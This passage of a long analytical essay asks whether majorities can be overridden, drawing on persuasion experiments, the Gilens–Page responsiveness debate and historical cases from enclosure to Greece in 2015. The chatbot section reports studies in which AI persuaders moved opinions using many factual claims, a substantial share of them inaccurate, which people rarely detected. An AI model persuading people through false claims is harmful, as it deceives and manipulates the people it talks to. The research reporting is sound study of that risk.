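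Each parent saw all four levels of use side by side, and some may have raised their offers because they thought higher offers were expected. In a second experiment, which left out the sentence about benefits, news of the harm lowered offers somewhat more than in the first, so parents do respond to risk. The ban question involved no money, and the researchers did not ask what parents would pay to have AI removed from every school, so nobody can calculate a product market surplus as researchers did for TikTok.

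The study also did not find a settled majority against AI in schools. The 57% appeared only after parents had read about one experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. That experiment also tested an AI tutor that guided students through problems instead of giving them the answers, and found little or no harm from it. If parents had also read about the tutor, they might have preferred a rule about which tools schools use.

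### Chatbots against champion debaters

A few sentences about one experiment turned a minority of parents into a majority. An AI that can talk to each person for 15 minutes might change more minds, in whichever direction its operator chose. If it can, a government or company opposed by most people may be able to persuade them instead of overriding them.

Two large studies from 2025 found that chatbots can shift political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and his co-authors had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss more than 700 political issues with 19 AI models. The version they tuned hardest for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and nearly a third of its factual claims were inaccurate. In general, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less truthful. Between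 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and his co-authors tested chatbots during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. Again, some of the chatbots' claims were false, and in all three countries the chatbots made more false claims when supporting the candidate on the right.

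Neither study compared the chatbots with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

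Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. One group was made up of roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people in a persuasion tournament. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

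| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance.

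AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. But the debaters had chosen the ten proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, so opinions on them may have been easier to change than opinions on abortion or immigration.

### Winning by volume

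The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, its conversations contained about 12 factual claims, down from 37.

Across all the groups of people and versions of AI, those that made more factual claims moved opinions further. The limit changed several things at once, so it can't prove that the number of claims caused the difference. A long, fast reply also gives the reader less time to think of objections. Either way, the debaters lost to an AI that wrote faster, and these results show little sign that it reasoned better or understood people better.

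Surprisingly, true and false claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An honest operator could therefore leave voters better informed, but a dishonest one would face almost no penalty from the people it was talking to.

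In the fourth experiment, AI and 18 professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the fundraisers had to type, which is not how most of them had learned to raise money. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also easier than signing up for a monthly donation.

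Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered about politics, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave people in the charity experiment another £1, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much those people donated.

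### From a paid conversation to a country

If 60% of citizens in the country where cash is disappearing wanted to keep it, and card companies used chatbots to change their minds, the experiments suggest that each conversation would work quite well for a while. But the companies would first have to get people to talk to the chatbots. Participants in the British experiments had agreed to spend a median of 14 minutes on a conversation and were paid about £12 an hour, while most people close an advertisement in seconds.

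But a company could pay people too. At £12 an hour, 14 minutes costs £2.80, so conversations with 15 million people would cost £42 million. That is a large advertising budget, but an industry that would collect a fee on every purchase in the country could afford it. Many citizens would refuse, and those with the firmest views might be the most likely to refuse.

The companies' opponents could also use chatbots. Suppose a conversation with either side moves a person 13 points in that side's direction, and that the effects add up. If each side reaches half the population, average opinion does not change. If the card companies reach half the population and the defenders of cash reach a tenth, average opinion moves 13 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 5.2 points towards the companies. With the 1.9-point effect that remained after several months, it would move less than one point.

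Nobody knows whether the effects would add up in this way. Each conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had one persuader, so the experiments can't show what happens when a person hears 37 claims for a cashless economy on Monday and 37 against it on Tuesday. The person might adopt the view with the better evidence, or might give up trying to work out who is right and keep their original opinion, which would favour whichever side already had the majority.

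The contest could still be unfair if both sides had equal access to chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions they will argue for. If the company behind the best model set it not to defend cash, the company could influence the result without sending anyone a message. The defenders of cash could switch to another model, but it would be weaker.

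People also talk to chatbots repeatedly, and the experiments did not test the effect of this. An effect that fades over several months might last if a person's usual assistant repeated its arguments every week, or people might get used to the arguments and stop listening. The experiments also used chatbots that were unfamiliar to the participants, and an assistant that someone has trusted for years could be more persuasive.

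If the card companies won a majority, whether those citizens had consented would depend on how they were persuaded. Citizens who changed their minds because they learned that cash was expensive to handle, and didn't change them back after hearing the counterargument, would have consented in the ordinary sense. Agreement based on false figures would be much weaker evidence of consent. A researcher could correct the figures and ask the same people again, but most countries hold a referendum on a question only once.

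Persuasion that fades could still win that referendum, because the card companies would need to shift opinion for only a few days around the vote. Ten months later most people might again want to keep cash, but by then the banks could have begun removing their cash machines.

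## Whether laws follow majority opinion

Few laws go to a referendum, so citizens who wanted shops to keep accepting cash would usually have to get a legislature to act. Political scientists have tried to measure how readily legislatures respond to public opinion, and the best-known American study concluded that the opinions of average citizens make almost no difference. Critics have shown that the evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than it looked, but they have not shown that everyone's opinion counts equally.

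### Measuring responsiveness

*Policy responsiveness* is how much the chance that a government adopts a policy rises with public support for it. To estimate it, researchers collect survey questions about proposed policies, check which of the proposals the government later adopted, and fit an equation:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + error

Each proposal is one observation. *Policy* is 1 if the government adopted the proposal and 0 if it did not, and *Preferences* is the share of the public in favour. The slope, β, measures responsiveness. The constant, α, is the chance of adoption for a proposal that nobody supports, so a higher α means the government adopts more proposals at every level of support. The error term covers everything else that affects adoption, such as a recession or a scandal.

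Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.4. A proposal with 20% support then has an 18% chance of adoption, and one with 80% support has a 42% chance. That increase in support more than doubles the chance of adoption, but the proposal with 80% support is still more likely to fail than pass. Even if α were 0 and β were 1, a proposal with 60% support would fail 40% of the time. Under strict majority rule, every proposal with less than 50% support would fail and every one with more would pass, so the chance of adoption would jump from 0 to 1 at 50% support instead of rising steadily.

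A high β also doesn't prove that public opinion caused the result. A popular president might persuade people to support a tax cut that he was going to introduce anyway.

Published studies usually transform the percentages before fitting the equation, which makes their coefficients harder to interpret than the ones in this example. But within one study, a larger coefficient still means a stronger link between opinion and adoption.

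### The finding that average citizens don't count

Martin Gilens and a team of assistants collected 1,779 poll questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. Gilens used the respondents' incomes to estimate how much support each change had at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. The team then searched news reports and government records to see whether the government made each change within four years. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups, including trade unions, business associations and the National Rifle Association, had supported or opposed each change.

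In 2014, Gilens and his fellow political scientist Benjamin Page used these data to compare the influence of average citizens (the 50th income percentile), affluent citizens (the 90th) and interest groups. The table shows how strongly each group's preferences were linked with whether a policy was adopted.

| Whose views | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
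| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found almost no link between the opinions of average citizens and government policy once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Before that adjustment, average citizens' opinions seemed to matter a good deal. After it, they estimated that the government would make a change about 30% of the time whether few or most average citizens wanted it. The estimate was 18% when one in five affluent people wanted the change and 45% when four in five did.

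Gilens and Page acknowledge that average citizens often get the policies they want, since average and affluent Americans often agree. But they argue that average citizens get those policies only because the affluent want them too.

Even large majorities often failed to get a change they wanted. The government made the change about 30% of the time when a narrow majority of the public favoured it, and about 43% of the time when 80% did. Gilens and Page attribute this partly to the founders' decision to restrain majorities by dividing power among two chambers of Congress, a president and the states. The same obstacles limited the affluent. Proposals that both they and the interest groups strongly supported succeeded only about 56% of the time. One that failed, during Bill Clinton's presidency, would have added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

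### Telling two similar groups apart

If a president's two advisers nearly always agree, it is hard for an outsider to tell which one he listens to. The evidence has to come from the few times they disagree, and he may have had other reasons for those decisions.

Omar Bashir, a political scientist at Princeton, argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's study had this problem. In their data, the correlation between the opinions of average and affluent citizens was 0.94, where 1 means that the two groups' support rose and fell exactly in step. Gilens and Page attributed some of this to errors that affected both groups' survey answers. Their correction reduced the correlation to 0.78, which is still high.

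Bashir tested Gilens and Page's method on artificial data in which he had set each group's influence, giving average citizens about 0.4 and the affluent 0.76. In over a fifth of the trials, the method produced an estimate of practically no influence for average citizens. A near-zero estimate is therefore weaker evidence that they lack influence than it seems. It is still some evidence, because a true influence of 0.41 was only about 40% as likely as one of 0.03 to produce the published result. Gilens replied to Bashir in 2016 with *Simulating Representation: The Devil's in the Detail*.

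Bashir also counted the outcomes of the 185 proposals on which average and affluent citizens took opposite sides. Average citizens got their way on 47% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the popular summary of the study, that the rich almost always win such disputes.

It doesn't quite show that the two groups were equally powerful, either. Across the whole set, the government made the proposed change only a third of the time, so opponents of a change should win about two-thirds of the time. Average citizens opposed the change in these disputes more often than the affluent did, so they should have won slightly more than half if the disputes were otherwise like the rest of the data. The affluent may therefore have had an edge, though with only 185 cases the difference could easily be chance.

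Bashir also reports that when neither average nor affluent citizens favoured a change, the government still made it 23% of the time. So laws that most people say they don't want are fairly common. But the figure includes changes that people only mildly disliked, and doesn't show how many anyone tried to stop.

### Getting what you want by coincidence

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), the political scientist Peter Enns argued that average citizens would lose little even if politicians listened only to the affluent. Support among average citizens and the affluent differed by 10 percentage points or less on 82% of the policy proposals he examined. On the rest, the proposals most popular with one group still tended to be the most popular with the other.

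In a hypothetical example from Enns, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% of middle-income people and 40% of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both proposals, but school funding has more support than the minimum wage in each group. A government with the time and money for only one proposal would choose schools whichever group it listened to. Enns calls this *coincidental representation*.

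He then estimated each proposal's chances if the government had ignored the affluent and been as responsive to middle-income people as Gilens thought it was to the affluent. The new estimate fell outside the original estimate's margin of error for only about 6% of all proposals. When he compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats, using questions from 1999 to 2002, the figure was 55%. Which party's supporters a government listens to seems to matter much more than which of these two income groups it listens to.

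Most middle-income people want to raise the minimum wage, but most affluent people do not. Enns counts the groups as having similar wishes because both rank the two proposals in the same order. This comparison leaves out whether more than half of each group supports a policy, which determines whether a majority has consented to it.

Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. He and Page had already argued that the groups disagree about important matters, including trade, taxes, the regulation of companies and abortion, and that people should have actual influence over policy. People who get the policy they want have had nothing imposed on them, even if nobody listened to them. But their position is insecure. If the government in the country where cash is disappearing protected cash only because affluent voters liked it, the card companies would need to win over only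 those voters, and everyone else would lose cash regardless of their opinions.

### How a comparison can hide influence

In a 2012 book, Gilens tried to separate the income groups by keeping only the proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. The affluent and the poor (the 10th percentile) differed by that much on 723 proposals. On these, the link between a group's support and a proposal's adoption was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor.

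Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this method can make an influential group look powerless, although it seems a sensible way to find out whom a government listens to and other researchers copied it. He attributes the misleading result to *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that appears in each part of a data set disappears or reverses in the combined data.

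The table below uses invented numbers to show how this works. Each row stands for 100 proposals, and in every row the poor and the affluent are 20 points apart.

| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| The affluent | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| The poor | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| The poor | 60% | 40% | 30% |

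In both halves of the table, the government adopts a larger share of proposals as support among the poor rises. The share rises from 30% to 40% among proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do, and from 20% to 30% among those that the poor like more.

When the two halves are combined, the government adopts 30% of the proposals whether 20%, 40% or 60% of the poor are in favour. The figure for 40% support is the average of 40% in one row and 20% in the other. The opinions of the poor now seem to make no difference. For the affluent, the same calculation gives adoption rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, so their opinions seem to matter a great deal.

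The pattern disappears because proposals that the affluent like more start with a better chance of adoption and also tend to have less support among the poor. Keeping only proposals with large gaps between the two groups strengthens that second tendency. Support among the poor must be below 90% if the affluent like a proposal over 10 points more than the poor do, and above 10% if the poor like it over 10 points more.

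When Enns allowed for the head start in the real data, the link was 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. When he simulated a government that responded equally to both groups, Gilens's method typically gave a link of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found.

Other researchers had used the same approach to compare men and women, and concluded that American policy ignores what women want or even moves against it. Women are more than half the population and more likely to vote than men, so a politician who ignored or opposed what they want would be taking a large risk. Enns found that the gender result also disappeared once he allowed for a head start for proposals that men liked more.

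### Two explanations for the same numbers

Enns warns against concluding that the poor have as much influence as the affluent, and the invented table shows why.

One explanation of the table is that the government responds to both groups equally. In that case, each extra point of support from either group raises the share of proposals adopted by a quarter of a point, and proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do get another 10 points for some other reason, such as business lobbying. Another explanation is that the government ignores the poor, adopting 10% of proposals regardless of opinion, plus half a point for each point of support among the affluent. Both explanations fit the four figures in the last column exactly, so the table can't show which is right.

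Enns had the same difficulty with realistic data. When he simulated a government that responded only to the affluent, his corrected method still showed a link of 0.31 between policy and the preferences of the poor. It showed the same link for the affluent when he simulated a government that responded only to the poor. He concludes that Gilens's data can't establish whether policy responds to either group.

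The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?*, asked Enns whether the political conclusions change much, given the head start for proposals that the affluent like more than other people do. Enns replied that this may not be an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut in Medicare. Proposals like this had a better chance of passing, but that would hardly have helped the roughly 83% of affluent people who didn't support it.

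Gelman's reading is easier to defend for popular proposals. Among proposals that most affluent people want, those the poor want less do better than those the poor want more, and Enns accepts that this may be an advantage. For unpopular proposals, he suggests that billionaires, large corporations or politicians might be responsible. Two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, can together earn enough to reach the 90th percentile of income, so the opinions of people at that level are a poor guide to what billionaires want.

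If he is right about unpopular proposals, a very small group can sometimes get laws passed that both the poor and the affluent oppose. This would be much closer to imposed change than a disagreement between teachers and their lower-paid neighbours. But the data don't separately measure what the very rich want, so his explanation remains a suggestion.

### The public as a whole

The data can't separate income groups, so Enns compared the public as a whole with organised interests, whose views differ enough from the public's for the method to tell them apart. The link with adoption was 3.11 for public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions, on a different scale from the figures above. The difference between the public and business was small enough to be due to chance.

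This is good evidence that American policy tends to move with public opinion, even after accounting for what business wants, but weaker evidence that the public has power. The opinions of the affluent and of the whole public have a correlation of 0.95, so a government that listened only to the affluent would look responsive to everyone. The public can also lose often when the link is strong, as in the example where β was 0.4. Enns's result does not change the finding that even an 80% majority usually fails to get the change it wants.

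European studies have often reported unequal influence too. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found it in Germany, Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands, and Ruben Mathisen in Norway. Private donations play a smaller part in election campaigns in these countries than in the United States, so if the findings are right, campaign money can't be the whole explanation. Politicians in all three tend to be better educated and better paid than the people they represent, and may share affluent voters' views without anyone paying them to.

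But Enns names Schakel and Mathisen among those who followed Gilens's approach, so the same doubt applies to their results. Several other European studies used the gap in support between two groups to predict whether a policy would be adopted, and he argues that this can't settle the matter either. Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen, who studied redistribution in rich democracies, reached a different conclusion, finding that governments largely give the middle class what it wants.

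Actual votes can avoid some of the problems with surveys. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared how California's legislators voted on 77 issues with how the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals in referendums. They did not find that poorer people were less well represented. But the study covers only one state and only questions that had already reached the ballot.

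### Changes that never become a proposal

Every study of this kind begins with a list of proposals. Gilens and Page's list is broader than the bills Congress seriously considered, so it includes some ideas that politicians refused to discuss. Even so, it includes only ideas that someone had put into words and a pollster thought worth asking about.

In their 1962 article *Two Faces of Power*, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power often works before this point. They describe a professor who resents a long-standing university policy and decides to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing. He may fear that he will seem disloyal, that his colleagues will disagree, or that a committee will shelve his proposal. Anyone who studied only the faculty's votes would conclude that the policy had no opponents.

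Bachrach and Baratz's point applies to whole societies. Somebody who can keep an issue from coming up doesn't have to win a vote on it, whereas the chairwoman who led Ada, Ben and Cara to a bad result by choosing the order of votes still had to win each one.

It is hard to show that a powerful group has kept an issue out of politics, because the issue may be absent since people are content. Matthew Crenson looked for evidence in the 1960s by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the local economy, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the subject off Gary's agenda for years, with little open lobbying. The towns also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove his argument. But a researcher who measured Gary's responsiveness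 to public opinion in 1955 using only the proposals under discussion might not have counted the dirty air as a defeat for anyone.

The data also leave out changes that come through markets. Shops can stop taking cash without any new law, so researchers have no policy decision to compare with public opinion. Such a change enters the data only if someone proposes a law to stop it and a pollster asks about the proposal.

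People who oppose a bill win if the legislature does nothing, but a majority that opposes a market change needs the legislature to act. In the American data, even proposals with 80% support usually failed. Opponents of a new technology such as AI face the same problem, because companies can release it without a law but citizens usually need a law to restrict it.

A four-year limit is also short for a change that takes decades. Under Gilens and Page's method, a cash law that failed at first but passed six years later would count as a defeat for the majority. A law that passed at once would count as a victory, even if most shops found ways around it before the legislature repealed it ten years later.

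## Historical cases of change that majorities opposed

Historians can follow a change for much longer than four years, and can study changes that no legislature debated. For each, they can ask what people said they wanted, how anyone measured it, what people did about it, what happened, and what they said afterwards. The records are best for short disputes in the past fifty years and worst for enclosure and industrialisation in Britain, which took centuries and come closest to the kind of change in question.

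### Enclosure and industrialisation in Britain

In much of medieval England, villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields and shared the right to graze animals on common land. Landowners gradually replaced this system with separate, hedged farms, a process called *enclosure*. In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Polanyi (1944) endorsed a description of enclosure as "a revolution of the rich against the poor". He acknowledged that enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land. But landlords who turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture needed fewer workers, and they often pulled down the houses of the people who had farmed there.

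Like the villagers, the Crown opposed enclosure. From the 1490s to the 1640s, kings and their ministers tried to stop landlords from emptying villages. Landlords escaped punishment by getting their servants onto juries, or by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture so that it passed for a ploughed field. In 1549 government forces killed several thousand peasants who had rebelled in Norfolk. Polanyi argued that the laws against enclosure still helped by slowing it enough for people who lost their land to find other work. But he did not measure the delay, and he accepted that the laws never seemed to obstruct enclosure seriously.

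Parliament later sided with the landowners, passing more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914 that covered about a fifth of England. It usually wanted evidence that the owners of at least three-quarters of the land agreed. This measured consent by land owned rather than by number of people, so a landlord who owned 80% of a parish could meet the threshold alone, even if forty families shared the rest.

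Polanyi also claimed that governments deliberately built the market system that its supporters described as leaving things alone. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not", he wrote. In 1834 Parliament restricted poor relief so that people who could work would have to accept the market wage. In 1844 it tied the supply of banknotes more tightly to gold, and in 1846 it began opening the country to cheap foreign grain. Enforcing the new system took far more officials than Britain had ever employed.

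From the 1860s Parliament also passed laws to protect people from the results, such as rules for mines, food inspections and compensation for injured workers. Germany, Austria and France introduced similar laws. The politicians behind them ranged from Catholics to enemies of the Church and from socialists to violent opponents of socialism. Because these politicians shared no ideology, Polanyi inferred that they were all reacting to harm that markets had caused. He called the spread of markets and the reaction against it the *double movement*.

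If Polanyi is right, British governments made decisions that a majority might have voted against if they had been allowed to vote. Even after the Reform Act of 1832, only about one man in five could vote in England and Wales, and no women could. In 1842 the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, brought Parliament a petition with more than three million signatures, and the House of Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing them. Polanyi says they wanted the vote to stop the market from ruining their lives. Some surely did, but the signatures show only that people wanted the vote, and there was no poll of the signatories' views on factories.

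The protective laws don't show what most people wanted either. The jurist A. V. Dicey, whom Polanyi relies on here, looked for evidence that the public had demanded such laws before Parliament passed them and found none.

Some workers who lived through the industrial revolution later recorded what they thought. *Working class autobiography in the industrial revolution* (Griffin, 2013) draws on nearly 400 of their autobiographies, and Griffin concludes elsewhere that the writers did not see themselves as downtrodden. One of them was Benjamin Shaw, a skilled textile worker who looked back on his life in 1836. By then, according to Humphries in *Through the Mill*, he had buried his wife and four of his children and lost a leg to disease caused by unhealthy working conditions. Hudson (2013), in *Liberty’s Dawn*, calls Griffin's argument brave because most historians have taken a darker view.

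Few of the autobiographies are by women, as Griffin points out, and none are by people who died young or never learned to write. Even if most workers were glad of their wages by 1840, their grandparents may have opposed losing the commons in 1790. The records can't show whether a majority held either view.

### The Soviet Union's vote to continue

On 17 March 1991 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held a referendum on preserving the country as "a renewed federation of equal sovereign republics". The Presidential Library's *All-Union referendum on ‘Preservation of renovated Union’* reports that 148.5 million of the 185.6 million registered voters took part. About 76% of those who took part voted yes, or roughly 61% of everyone registered. The Supreme Council of the USSR (1991), the country's parliament, declared the decision final and binding, but the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by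 the end of December.

The 1991 Soviet referendum was a poor measure of what people wanted, so it is a less clear case of a majority losing than it seems. *Referendum in the Soviet Union* (1991), a report by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, an American government body that sent observers, criticizes the question for combining several proposals but allowing only one answer. The question kept the word "socialist", so a person who wanted the union but not socialism could not say so. Anyone who wanted a looser union had to choose between voting for Gorbachev's version and voting against any union. Officials in some places also attracted voters with beer, cigarettes and lemons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR Clings to Union*, which mentions reports of soldiers voting more than once.

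Six of the fifteen republics boycotted the referendum, and others added their own questions. In Ukraine, 70% voted for Gorbachev's union, but 80% also approved a statement that Ukraine should join a union only as a sovereign state. People who voted yes to both may have wanted a union that could not overrule Ukraine.

In August, communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days. Ukraine's parliament then declared independence, and on 1 December more than 90% of Ukrainian voters approved it on a turnout of 84%. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union.

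Whether the Soviet breakup went against the majority therefore depends on which majority counts. If it is the majority of all Soviet voters, the three leaders overrode it. But keeping Ukraine in the union would have meant overriding nine in ten Ukrainian voters, who had answered a simpler question with more recent events in mind.

Russians have the best claim that their leaders ignored them, because nobody asked them about dissolving the Soviet Union. Yet few tried to stop it. The Russian parliament, which had many communist members, ratified the agreement that ended the union by 188 votes to 6. In most years since, the Levada Centre, a Russian pollster, has found that a majority regret the collapse, including 66% in 2018. The vote and the polls suggest that Russians acquiesced and later regretted it, which falls short of having the change imposed on them.

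### Russia's vote on economic reform

In January 1992, President Boris Yeltsin's government began moving Russia to a market economy by lifting controls on most prices. Prices rose by about 2,500% in a year, wiping out people's savings. In his foreword to Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz compares the reforms to the Bolsheviks' forced transformation of the country seventy years earlier. He reports that the economy shrank by almost half and that the share of people in poverty rose from 2% to nearly 50%.

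In April 1993, after more than a year of market reforms, Yeltsin's opponents in parliament put his economic policy to a referendum, apparently expecting to win. Turnout was 64%, and about 53% of those who voted approved of the policy. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that reformers imposed the market on an unwilling people.

But the ballot also asked voters whether they had confidence in Yeltsin, and his campaign told supporters to answer the four questions "yes, yes, no, yes". Many may have been choosing him over parliament without thinking much about prices. That autumn he dissolved parliament illegally and had tanks fire on its building. In the December elections the main pro-reform party won only about 15% of the party vote, behind a nationalist party with 23%. Two years later the government sold some of the country's most valuable companies cheaply to a few businessmen,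 without a referendum. The 1993 vote is therefore good evidence only that a majority tolerated the early reforms.

### France in 1983

Polanyi thought that currency markets had repeatedly defeated elected governments. In France in 1936, a government led by the socialist Léon Blum took office on the condition that it would not stop people from moving gold abroad. Investors who disliked its policies could therefore take their money out, so Polanyi thought its reforms were bound to fail. Lindblom gives a similar account of how investors limit democracies.

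François Mitterrand's government seemed to have the same experience. He became president in May 1981 with 51.8% of the vote, and his Socialist Party won a majority in parliament the next month. The government nationalised banks and large industrial companies, raised the minimum wage and pensions, and gave workers a fifth week of paid holiday. French households spent much of the extra money on imports, while France's neighbours were in recession and bought fewer French goods.

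The franc belonged to the European Monetary System, in which governments promised to keep their exchange rates nearly fixed. As the trade deficit grew, investors expected the government to devalue. An investor who foresees a 10% devaluation can change 100 francs into German marks and back afterwards for about 111 francs. The more investors do this, the more reserves the central bank must spend to support the franc, and the sooner the devaluation comes. France devalued in October 1981, June 1982 and March 1983.

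In March 1983 some of French President François Mitterrand's advisers wanted to leave the European Monetary System, let the franc fall and restrict imports. He hesitated for more than a week and then chose to stay. His government raised taxes, cut spending and limited how much money French tourists could take abroad.

Markets clearly narrowed Mitterrand's choices, but it is much less clear that a majority opposed what he did. The 51.8% who elected him had voted for a platform of 110 proposals, and some of them mainly wanted to remove his predecessor. These voters wanted more jobs and higher pay, but prices were rising by more than 10% a year and unemployment was still going up. The left lost many town halls in local elections earlier in the month that Mitterrand announced the new policy. In 1986 voters gave parliament to parties that promised to privatise companies and reduce the state's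 role further, and in 1988 they re-elected Mitterrand.

The French also showed that they could stop a policy they strongly opposed. In June 1984 perhaps a million people marched in Paris against a plan to bring private schools under closer state control, and the government dropped it. No comparable movement tried to bring back the economic programme of 1981. The government's reversal of that programme is therefore good evidence that currency markets can force a government to abandon its plans, but weak evidence that they overrode a majority.

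### Greece in 2015

Greece is a much closer example of imposed change. After its government could no longer borrow from investors in 2010, other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent it money on condition that it cut spending and raise taxes. The economy shrank by about a quarter. In January 2015 Greeks elected Syriza, a left-wing party that promised to end these policies.

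Negotiations failed in June, and the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, gave eight days' notice of a referendum on the lenders' latest terms. Greeks rushed to withdraw their savings. The European Central Bank refused to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks, so the government closed them and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61% voted to reject the terms, on a turnout of 62.5%. Eight days later Tsipras accepted a new agreement with conditions at least as strict.

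The Greek majority had used both an election and a referendum, but still got the kind of agreement it had rejected. The referendum was flawed because the ballot referred to two technical documents and the lenders said their offer had already lapsed. But there is no serious dispute that most Greeks disliked the terms.

Polls that summer typically found that about three-quarters of Greeks also wanted to keep the euro. The political scientist Stefanie Walter and her co-authors surveyed voters the day before the referendum. Most of those who expected a no vote to force Greece out of the euro planned to vote yes, while most of those planning to vote no expected further negotiations. The 61% no vote was therefore a vote for better terms inside the euro, which the lenders would not offer.

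In September Greeks voted again, knowing what Tsipras had signed. Syriza won with 35%, only slightly less than in January. Popular Unity, whose members had left Syriza because they opposed the agreement, got 2.9% and no seats. Turnout fell to 57%, and some who stayed at home may have concluded that voting was useless. Still, few voters chose the parties that would have left the euro.

One test of imposed change is whether the two wishes had to conflict. Here they conflicted partly because of the lenders' decisions. In July 2015 the IMF, itself a lender, said that Greece could not repay its debts without substantial relief from the other European governments, so more generous terms were at least possible. The September vote is therefore weaker evidence that Greeks accepted the terms.

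But the Greek majority's wishes conflicted with those of majorities in several other euro-area countries. Governments in Germany, Finland and Slovakia answered to taxpayers who did not want to lend Greece any more money, and a Greek majority had no obvious right to decide how much they lent. The change was imposed on Greeks, but with a large element of choice, because a majority could have refused it but judged that the consequences would be too severe.

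### When the opponents won

Austria finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in the late 1970s. Protests had grown during construction, and the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum for 5 November 1978 on a law allowing the plant to operate. Voters rejected the law by about 30,000 votes, with 50.5% against. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some opponents of his party probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

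A few weeks later, parliament banned nuclear power stations unless voters approved one in a referendum. Kreisky did not resign, and he won the next election with a larger majority. Supporters of the plant kept trying to reverse the referendum result, and in 1980 more than 420,000 people signed a petition to open it, but it stayed shut. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 the ban became broadly popular, and in 1999 parliament put it into the constitution.

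This very small majority defeated a project that industry, trade unions and the government wanted and had already paid for, partly because the decision was so simple. Opponents only had to withhold permission for a single plant. The state and its provinces owned the companies that had built it, and nobody could move it to another country.

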